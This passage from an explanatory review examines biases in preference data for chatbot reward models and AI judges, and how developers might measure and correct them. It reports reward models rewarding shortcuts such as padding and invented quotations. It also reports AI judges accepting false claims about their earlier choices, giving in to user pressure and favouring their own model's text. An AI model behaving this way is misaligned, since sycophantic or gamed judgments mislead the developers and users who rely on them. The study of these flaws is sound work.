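Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several shortcuts at once, such as length, tone and sycophancy. One part of their loss is the squared correlation between the score and each shortcut, added up over a batch of answers. Another part requires a larger score gap when two answers have similar shortcuts, because the choice is then harder to explain by shortcuts. An AI judge can measure features that are hard to count. The developer still has to list the shortcuts, and optimization can shift to one that isn't on the list.

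Software can help extend the list. Lamparth and colleagues describe an automated audit of the reward model they used, in which a program rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with an AI judge's preferences. The reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that the judge penalized, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. This approach finds differences between the reward model and the judge, so it misses any bias they share.

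Another approach adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a shortcut, and labels each answer the winner half the time. If the model scores the two answers differently, training pushes the scores together. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which of these constructed ties to use when there is room for only a few. For a simple model, they show that the push from a tie grows with

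tanh(|m| / 2)

where m is the model's current score gap between the two answers. A tie with no gap teaches nothing. They therefore train once on the ordinary data, run the model on all the candidate ties and keep those with the largest gaps. They prove that this is the best selection based on gaps alone, to a first approximation and if the shortcuts vary among the ties as they do in the training data.

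They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with two tasks. In the first, the better of two hotels depended mainly on price, distance and stars, but in the training data it also correlated with seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age. In the second, the safer of two answers was always preferred, and in training it usually contained more emojis. At test time, the researchers reversed the correlations with the irrelevant details and the emojis.

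| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. But Moya and colleagues had created the shortcuts, so they knew which details to change without affecting quality. With ordinary chatbot answers, someone has to decide whether a long answer and a short one are equally good, which the original labels did not settle.

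### Better questions and a little diagnostic data

Developers can correct a bias well when they know its form and the data vary in a way that lets them measure it, as with the position of an answer on the screen. In the earlier example, A should score 0.2 below B, but whichever answer comes second gains 0.5. A then wins 57% of the time when it comes second (a gap of +0.3) and 33% when it comes first (a gap of −0.7). The average of the two gaps is −0.2, the true value, and half the difference between them is 0.5, the effect of position. A model with a position term can recover both values if the developer recorded the order and showed A in both places.

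The same method doesn't work for length, because A is the longer answer wherever it appears. The developer has to change the display or the response mode instead.

A statistical model also can't recover preferences that annotators had no chance to express. A forced choice between A and B doesn't record how strongly an annotator feels, or whether she has an opinion at all. The model can assign her a strength of preference or a probability that she guessed, but if each person makes only one choice, those numbers come from the model's assumptions.

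Asking in two ways doesn't guarantee a better dataset either. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students rated answers singly and also chose between them, at different times. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs both ways. A student's ratings and choice favored the same answer, or both showed a tie, in 60% of cases and favored opposite answers in about 12%. Merging the two kinds of label hardly changed overall agreement (0.45 instead of 0.44, where 1 is perfect). On pairs where the students' choices had been broadly consistent, agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Merging treats both judgments as measurements of the same thing, which they may not be. The merged labels could still be better on average, since lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

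Defenders of correction can reply that a developer doesn't need to replace the whole dataset. A richer model and a small amount of diagnostic data may be enough. Suppose a developer has 100,000 side-by-side choices and pays annotators to judge another 2,000 pairs both ways, with separate ratings as well as choices. The developer then fits

gap when choosing = Δ + b × (difference in length)

gap when rating = Δ

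and subtracts the estimated b from the large dataset. If b is 0.3 for each doubling of length, 2,000 pairs would typically measure it to within about 0.06, assuming that lengths within a pair usually differ by about a factor of two. With 200 pairs the typical error would be about 0.2, too large to be useful.

This is a strong reply, since collecting the extra judgments costs little compared with collecting a new dataset. But the developer has to treat separate ratings as the better standard, at least for length, and assume that b is similar across topics. A bias that affects both kinds of judgment would remain.

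Researchers have tested only parts of this proposal. Moya and colleagues showed that a few hundred well-chosen pairs can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut, but they tested this in tasks where they controlled the shortcut. The earlier studies that trained on two kinds of human judgment didn't use one to estimate the bias in the other. None of these studies used a small set of human judgments collected in a second response mode to correct a large preference dataset and then checked the resulting chatbot for new biases.

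## Do AI judges avoid these biases?

Developers use AI judges mainly because they are fast and cheap. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that developers can give a judge new criteria just by rewriting its instructions, whereas human annotators would need retraining.

AI judges also avoid some of the problems with human annotators. They don't get tired, and earlier pairs can't influence their answers as long as the developer sends each pair in a separate request, because the judge then has no record of the earlier ones.

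Other problems come from how the question is asked, so replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't remove them. A developer still has to decide which answer to show first, what scale to use, and whether to ask for ratings or choices. GPT-3.5's ratings disagreed with its choices on 58% of pairs.

### Telling a judge it picked the other answer

After the switched-answer experiment on 50 people, Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the judge had picked the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger.

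Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Judges were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first described Response A as unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told the model that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused.

People missed 91% of their switches, but their task was harder because the AI judges still had both answers, their original choice and their reasons in the conversation.

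Wu therefore repeated the test with judges that had given only a letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. The increase was significant in only four of the 15 judges, although Wu's abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's result as if it were typical. Six judges rejected nearly all the false statements with or without their reasons, and one accepted fewer without them.

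Wu concludes that some judges recognize a false statement only by comparing it with their earlier reasoning. But the letter they had chosen was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 may simply have deferred to the user.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly told the judges which answer they had picked but pushed them to change their minds. The median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 judges, because Wu excluded two over a flaw in the procedure.)

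This matters when someone asks the judge to reconsider, or when several models discuss a pair before settling on a label. It doesn't affect a label that the developer records as soon as the judge chooses, so developers should save each judge's first answer before any reconsideration or discussion. Wu's judges included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

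### Asking the same judge again

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same question. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how often this happens by running three open models three times each with identical instructions. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie.

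The consistency figures below use a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers commonly want at least 0.8. The accuracy figures are for the summary task, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Consistency, summaries | Consistency, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
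| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations, so two of its runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with themselves about that often after two weeks, though on different tasks.

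Turning off the judge's randomness makes its judgments almost perfectly repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it makes judges worse, but the drops in the table are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs helped a little, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

Consistency also depended on what the judges were rating. When they scored summaries from 1 to 5, all three were much less consistent on fluency than the better two were on coherence. The way consistency was measured may explain part of this gap. If 95% of summaries deserve the same fluency score, two runs would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so even a few differences would give a low consistency figure.

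### Three scales for the same judgment

Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Both groups could use fractions, so a 3.5 on the first scale could become a 7 on the second and a 70 on the third. If the scale made no difference, the students and the AI judges would agree equally well on all three.

Averaged over all items, the judges' scores agreed most with the students' scores on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The number of points on the scale can't easily explain this, because agreement was higher on the 0–100 scale than on the 0–10 scale. The best scale also varied by type of task, so the result doesn't show that developers should always use 0–5.

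The researchers also compared each judge's scores across scales on a larger set of 5,497 items. The scores were fairly consistent for ratings of toxicity and sentence similarity, but much less so for chatbot answers and summaries, especially with weaker judges. Some of that inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, since the judges answered with the usual randomness. Still, a developer should check that a judge uses the 0–5 and 0–10 scales alike before doubling the 0–5 scores and pooling them with the 0–10 scores.

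### Judging safety research

AI judges have more trouble with material that experts find hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

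Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, but this is weak evidence of skill because there were only 92 pairs, many of which share a proposal. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing would usually produce.

The labels are noisy, which limits how well any judge could do. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other discussion pair only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterward was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. But noise doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, because Fable 5 was right only 64% of the time even on the 63 pairs where most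 of the other researchers' scores supported the label.

Some of the models' errors seem to have come from seeing the research question that each proposal responded to. Judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals in a pair responded to the same question, the models' justifications still relied mainly on this in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

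Changing the response mode had less effect on Fable 5, which scored 60% when comparing proposals and 58% when rating them one at a time. It could still have made errors on different pairs in the two modes.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers' schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The objection is reasonable, especially since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computing power to reason.

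AI models look much better on research tasks that have measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the result from Baig and colleagues, who didn't test Opus 5.5, and designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. Sherburn could also score the models on what their experiments achieved, whereas *TASTE* scores them on whether they agree with a researcher.

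### Checks that cost little

Many checks that are expensive to run with people cost far less with AI judges. Asking about 1,000 pairs five times in each order takes 10,000 answers. By Lambert's estimates, these would cost under $100 from an AI judge and at least $10,000 from human annotators, who would also remember many of the pairs.

A swapped-order test needs repeats in the original order as a baseline, for AI judges as well as people. Baig and colleagues ran both. They asked each model for the probability that one proposal was better, then measured how much its answer changed on average.

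| Judge | Change when the order was swapped | Change when asked again in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 8 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points |

The last column shows that most of the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro also appeared when the order stayed the same. Without that column, the model would seem extremely sensitive to order. Order had a clearer effect on Qwen3.7-Max.

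A developer can use the same approach to compare ratings with choices, one scale with another, or instructions with and without certain context. The results apply only to the model version tested. Companies can retrain or retire closed models at any time, which makes later comparisons unreliable or impossible (Bavaresco, 2025).

As with human labels, repeating an AI judgment can't correct a steady bias. If a judge picks a padded answer over a better, plain one in 60% of single runs, the majority of 25 runs will pick it about 85% of the time. Using several different judges helps only if they don't share the bias. Studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that AI judges often favor longer answers and that they give unusually high scores to text from their own model.

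### Agreement with biased labels

Developers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Anthropic explains in its description of *TASTE* that human judgment is the only standard available for the tasks that are hardest to verify. But if the way people were asked distorted their labels, judges that reproduce the distortion score higher on this test.

Suppose annotators choose between 100 pairs of answers shown side by side. They pick the better answer in 80 pairs, but in the other 20 they pick a worse answer because its length makes it look thorough. Two invented judges then evaluate the same pairs:

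| Judge | Correct on the 80 pairs | Correct on the 20 pairs | Agreement with annotators | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Makes some mistakes and is also misled by length | 70 | 0 | 90% | 70% |

The developer would choose the second judge. Its labels would train the reward model to score longer responses higher, and the high agreement rate would make those labels look trustworthy.

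Showing a judge examples of human labels can also raise agreement for the wrong reasons. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of particular researchers' scores, the models often relied on simple rules about those researchers' habits. In one justification, a model described a researcher as a "conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and predicted a score partly from the topics that person seemed to like. Such rules might predict the researcher's labels without helping the model recognize good research. Bavaresco also raises the problem that agreement on public datasets may be high because the labels leaked into the judge's training data.

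Developers can also test a judge on tasks with known answers, and the padding test for reward models works for judges too. If a judge agrees much more closely with people's side-by-side choices than with their separate ratings, and the ratings are just as repeatable as the choices, the judge may share a bias that the side-by-side display causes in people.

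## Which decision-analysis practices work with thousands of annotators?

Decision analysts have remedies for most of the biases described so far, but they developed them for small numbers of clients and experts, whom they could question for hours. They have tested few of these remedies in controlled experiments, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt admit at the end of their review. A developer who borrows one has to ask both whether it worked in interviews and whether it will work on an annotation form.

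### Which biases respond to logic

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort 26 biases by how hard they are to correct, and they class nine as easy. For example, people often judge two events happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, but few insist on this once an analyst explains the logic. People also neglect base rates (how common something is), so the analyst asks for the base rate separately and does the arithmetic. These corrections don't help AI developers much, because nearly all nine biases concern probabilities, which annotators rarely have to judge.

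Another twelve biases, including anchoring and the weighting biases, are hard to correct with logic and training. For example, pointing out the error isn't enough when someone gives too much weight to an attribute that has been split into many parts, so the usual advice is to change the question.

| Bias | Advice |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Avoid starting values, or use several that pull in different directions |
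| Range insensitivity | State the ranges, use swing weights or trade-offs, and cross-check |
| Equalizing bias | Have people rank the objectives before giving ratios |
| Splitting bias | Avoid dividing some objectives much more finely than others |
| Overlooked objectives | Ask for more objectives, and for extreme or unusual scenarios |

The last five are motivational biases, which arise when people want a particular result. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all five hard to correct. They suggest including people with opposing views, asking questions in more than one way, and making people accountable for their answers.

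The prominence effect isn't among the 26, although it is a likely problem in side-by-side choices.

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) starts from the view that people build many of their preferences while answering questions about them. It proposes a "building code" that describes what can go wrong in that process and gives guidelines for preventing it. The code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction, according to the paper. A developer should let annotators judge as casually as users do if the goal is to predict which answers users will click on. If the goal is to design a chatbot that serves users well, the developer has reason to slow annotators down and show them what they might miss.

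One objection is that careful construction makes preferences less typical. An annotator who has spent an hour weighing accuracy against warmth can probably defend her labels better, but users who haven't spent that hour may not agree with them. The evidence for careful construction is also thin. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply the code by training people in stages, ending with the real decision. The resulting weights appeared free of the prominence effect, but the only participants were two managers of oyster habitats.

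### What changes without an interviewer

In an annotation project, unlike in an interview, no analyst is there to notice when the annotator is confused, the values at stake may not be her own, and the developer reuses her answers for many later decisions.

Health economists have experience with all three. They ask members of the public how bad different health states are, so that health services can compare treatments. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with five levels each, which gives 3,125 possible states. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, interviewed 996 people in England. Each person made seven choices between states and answered ten time trade-off questions, which ask how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a given state. The researchers then fitted a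 model that assigns a value to all 3,125 states. A reward model likewise turns a few judgments from each of many people into scores for cases that nobody judged.

Removing the interviewer can reduce data quality. *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Jiang, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) compared interviews in the US with an online version that people completed alone.

| | With an interviewer (1,134 people) | Online, alone (501 people) |
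|---|---|---|
| Didn't give the worst state the lowest value | 12.2% | 41.3% |
| Finished every question in three steps or fewer | 3.7% | 15.8% |
| Estimated value of the worst state | −0.31 | 0.40 |
| Dimension with the most weight | Pain or discomfort | Mobility |

On this scale, 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, so the interviews put the worst state below death and the online answers put it well above. The median time per question was similar (50 seconds with an interviewer and 47 online), so haste doesn't fully explain the difference. But the online participants came from survey panels and earned a few dollars instead of $30, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gap comes from the missing interviewer. Trading away years of life is also much harder than choosing between two chatbot answers.

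When the renter's answers conflict, an analyst can ask her what she really wants, because she will live in the flat she picks. An annotator's own wants may be irrelevant, because she may be judging advice for a bereaved stranger or applying a company's policy on politics.

Errors in preference labels are harder to dismiss when the labels are reused. The renter's two answers to matching questions conflicted, but the near flat lost under both, so the analyst could still rule it out. A developer has no fixed list of options to check the labels against, because the labels will be used to score answers that don't exist yet.

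### Who may settle a contradiction

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold authority as a "mini-legislature" that represents the public.

Suppose an annotator picks a warm answer over an informative one, then rates the informative one higher. Her role determines who may decide which of the two judgments counts. The third column of the table below is an inference from Coyne's account, and the last column gives Coyne's own view.

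| Role | What her label should reflect | Who may settle the contradiction | Is agreement between annotators a suitable check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | What the designers would say | The designers | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | Anyone with better evidence, such as a specialist | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | What people in the community think | The annotator; if she has left, the developer should keep both answers | No |
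| Authority | Her decision as a representative | The annotator, or a rule fixed in advance | No |

Repeated items are suitable whatever role annotators play, because they compare each annotator only with herself. But how a developer uses the results should depend on the role. Removing inconsistent annotators is reasonable if they are standing in for the designers, but not if they hold authority, just as it would be wrong to expel legislators for changing their minds.

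OpenAI's InstructGPT team openly used annotators to extend its own judgment. It described the target as "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and generally turned away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's team in 2022 mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as collecting evidence. Both teams also discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which is the closest either came to having an analyst present. Coyne objects that in Anthropic's case these discussions diluted the annotators' independent judgment with the designers' own.

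Many instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. A developer could test this by asking half the annotators which answer best fits company policy and the other half which answer they prefer.

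The authority role is the hardest to set up because it requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer who agrees in advance to accept the result.

### Nine practices, one by one

The verdicts below concern ordinary annotation, in which people work alone on a form and the developer sees their answers later.

| Practice | Form it could take | Extra cost | Evidence from AI feedback and related labeling | Verdict |
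|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding anchors | Vary slider positions and answer order; hide an AI judge's pick until the annotator has answered | Almost none | Order and AI suggestions shift people's answers | Transfers |
| Showing ranges | Describe very good and very bad answers before the first item | A few minutes per person | No direct test | Untested |
| Cross-checking methods | Collect ratings as well as choices on a sample | Extra judgments on each sampled pair | Reveals many mismatches; no clear gain from merging the answers | Transfers in part |
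| Returning inconsistencies | Show the annotator her conflicting answers and ask which she stands by | A few minutes per session | No direct test | Untested during the session; does not transfer once she has left |
| Training | Practice items, feedback and a calibration period | Paid time and discarded early labels | Changed people's choices in a driving game, not always for the better | Transfers in part |
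| Splitting a judgment into parts | Separate questions about accuracy, tone and so on | More questions per item | Some evidence of better training data | Transfers in part |
| Prompting for overlooked objectives | Ask a pilot group what makes answers good or bad | One small pilot | No direct test | Untested |
| Allowing "no preference" | Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" | Fewer decisive comparisons | People use ties often; effects on reward models are mixed | Transfers |
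| Using varied judges | Recruit people with different backgrounds and views | Recruitment | Averages out individual leanings but not shared ones | Transfers in part |

Anchoring is easier to avoid with many annotators than with one client. An interviewer can repeat a search from the opposite side, but the client will remember the first one. A developer can start the slider low for half the annotators and high for the rest, so no one has to see both. Hiding an AI judge's pick at first should also add little time, since the AI suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' study didn't make workers faster. If the pick has to stay visible, the developer could ask annotators for one reason it might be wrong. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite research in which thinking of reasons against an anchor weakened its effect.

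Showing ranges is promising, partly because of a 1980 study that Carlson and Bond cite. Researchers surveyed high school students and used their answers to predict which colleges they would apply to a year later. Before answering, some students saw a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their applications better than other students' answers did. This is better evidence than a gain in consistency, because the researchers compared the answers with what the students later did.

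Asking too much of people at the start can overwhelm them, though. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) had 100 people in Germany rank ten health states and death before valuing the states. The ranking took about ten minutes and overwhelmed many of them, so the main study omitted it. A developer should probably show annotators the range of answers without making them rank the answers. Rubric weights are a simpler case because few people set them. An analyst can interview those people and elicit swing weights in the usual way.

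Cross-checking can measure how much methods disagree, but it doesn't tell the developer how to resolve the disagreement. Devlin and colleagues combined trade-offs and choices in a single model, which uses the data efficiently but assumes procedure invariance, meaning that both methods elicit the same preferences. A developer who pools ratings and choices this way should first report the mismatch rate, because the combined score won't show it.

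Good evidence from interviews supports showing people their own inconsistencies. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, participants valued ten health states, then saw the states ranked by their answers and could withdraw any answers that looked wrong. Forty of the 100 withdrew at least one. The share of people who had valued a worse state above a better one fell from 13% to 6%. Withdrawing the same number of answers at random would have reduced it only to about 11%, so people were finding real problems. The step took 3.4 minutes and didn't significantly change the average values.

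Asking people to review their answers may be harder online. Interviewers had to press some of the German participants to do it, and Jiang and colleagues dropped the step from their online version because it was too difficult to explain without an interviewer. A message like "You chose A but rated B higher. Which do you stand by?" is simpler than a ranking of ten health states. If it appears immediately after each conflict, however, annotators may learn to avoid it by making their ratings match their choices. Showing all the conflicts at the end of the session, as in the German study, should make this less likely.

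Training seems to help people use a difficult method. In the first national studies with the new health questionnaire, at least 20% of people failed to give the worst health state the lowest value. The organizers then added three practice questions, a prompt after each answer and regular checks on the interviewers. In the German study, which used all of these, only 6% failed. The studies were in different countries, so the additions may not explain the whole improvement.

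The value of training annotators depends on what they are taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow two different rules in a driving game, and one rule led to a worse learned reward. Training is easiest to justify when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, because learning the designers' standard is then part of the job.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting judgments into parts, because different parts call for different roles. The dose in a medical answer is a question of fact, while the developer may decide how formal the answer should sound. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks. Coyne cites Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that feedback on separate aspects outperformed overall judgments. But someone has to combine the parts, and Coyne leaves open who should set the weights. Splitting can also introduce the splitting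 bias.

Having many annotators may help a developer find overlooked objectives. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people miss important objectives of their own, and that they list more when someone gives them general categories and challenges them to continue. They also report that people produce better and more varied ideas when they work separately than when they brainstorm together. A developer could ask 50 annotators, working alone, what makes an answer good or bad, and merge their lists before writing the form. A long list does little harm at this stage because the developer can later give any item a weight of zero.

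Analysts depend on clients being able to call two options equal, since clients answer a matching question by adjusting one option until it is as good as the other. An annotation form should also accept "equally good", with a separate button for "I can't judge", because a reward model can learn from the first answer but not the second. Ties don't reliably improve reward models, but a developer can discard recorded ties later and can't recover them from forced choices.

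Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using varied judges mainly to counter motivational biases. For example, an engineer who wants a power plant built and a neighbor who doesn't will probably err in opposite directions. Annotators who work alone also avoid the discussion that can push workshop groups toward more extreme views. But recruiting a varied group doesn't remove effects of the display, because these can bias people with opposite views in the same way.

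### Pay, speed and guessing what the client wants

Motivational biases in decision analysis usually come from caring about the outcome, as when a bidder underestimates a project's cost to win the contract. Annotators rarely care which of two chatbot answers wins, but they do care about their pay and getting more work.

Flat pay per item rewards speed over accuracy, according to the review *Counting on Consensus* (2026). If each comparison pays $1, someone who takes two minutes earns $30 an hour and someone who takes six earns $10. The problem is worse when items vary in difficulty. Pairs of long answers take the longest to read, so they pay the least per hour, and annotators save the most effort on them by picking the longer answer. Time limits have similar effects. A developer can reduce the pressure to rush by paying by the hour or by the expected reading time of each pair.

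Bonuses for accuracy help in some cases, but *Counting on Consensus* notes that this depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. Preferences rarely have clear criteria, so the developer needs some questions with accepted answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which each annotator judged nine pairs of answers, including two such "golden questions", and could earn a performance bonus. For the other seven, the researchers used only pairs on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer more than a 90% chance of winning. This let them treat the existing label as correct, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about close calls, where paying people to match an answer key encourages them to guess what its author prefers.

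OpenAI's 75% agreement threshold creates the same incentive. This is harmless if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, because their task is to guess what the designers would say, but it is a serious problem if the developer wants evidence of what the annotators think. Coyne warns that a company could then present its own preferences as the judgment of independent people and appear less responsible for the results.

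The tools that analysts use against motivated answers mostly don't transfer to annotators' preferences. A scoring rule rewards an expert for the accuracy of her forecast, and imaginary bets test whether she believes her own estimate. Both methods need an uncertain fact, and an annotator's own preference isn't one. Even for forecasts, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe the evidence for scoring rules as mixed, because wrong predictions have little consequence for the expert. Questions about other people are an exception. If an annotator estimates what share of users would prefer answer A, the developer can survey users and reward accurate estimates.

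### What a check budget can buy

Suppose a developer repeats 400 comparisons and annotators change their answer on 20% of them. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. This is precise enough to judge the project as a whole. By Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human preference, the repeats cost $400 to $4,000, less than 1% of a $500,000 contract.

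It is harder to judge whether a 20% rate is acceptable. Liu and colleagues, who proposed monitoring annotators with repeated questions, point out that the link between label quality and the trained model's performance is unclear. A repeat rate is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a form. With 400 repeats for each version, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the developer would probably notice a six-point improvement but could easily miss a three-point one.

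The same budget is far too small for judging individuals. Spread over 100 annotators, it buys four repeats each, and the standard error for one person is 20 points. Suppose 95 of the annotators change their answers 20% of the time and five flip coins. If the developer flags everyone who changes at least two of four answers, the expected result is:

| | Annotators | Chance of a flag | Expected number flagged |
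|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 95 | 18% | 17.2 |
| Coin-flippers | 5 | 69% | 3.4 |

About five in six of the people flagged would be ordinary annotators. Reducing each person's standard error to 5 points takes 64 repeats per person, or 6,400 in all.

Easy pairs are a cheaper way to screen for carelessness. If one answer is plainly off topic, a careful annotator might pick it 5% of the time, while someone choosing at random picks it half the time. If the developer uses four such pairs and flags anyone who picks the off-topic answer at least twice, the screen would catch 69% of people choosing at random and wrongly flag 1.4% of careful annotators. The off-topic answer should sometimes be the longer one, or people who always pick the longer answer will pass.

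Spreading repeats over many people is better for judging the project as a whole. If annotators' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, four repeats from each of 100 people give a standard error of 2.2 points for the overall rate, compared with 3.7 points for 40 repeats from each of ten people.

Comparing ratings with choices costs more. For 400 pairs that annotators have already compared once, the developer needs a second choice and two rounds of ratings. These 1,200 extra judgments cost $1,200 to $12,000. Buying them early is best, because a developer who finds a large mismatch between ratings and choices in the first batch can still change the form before most of the labels arrive. In the typical contract described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the vendor delivers data weekly, and the first weeks are for calibration.
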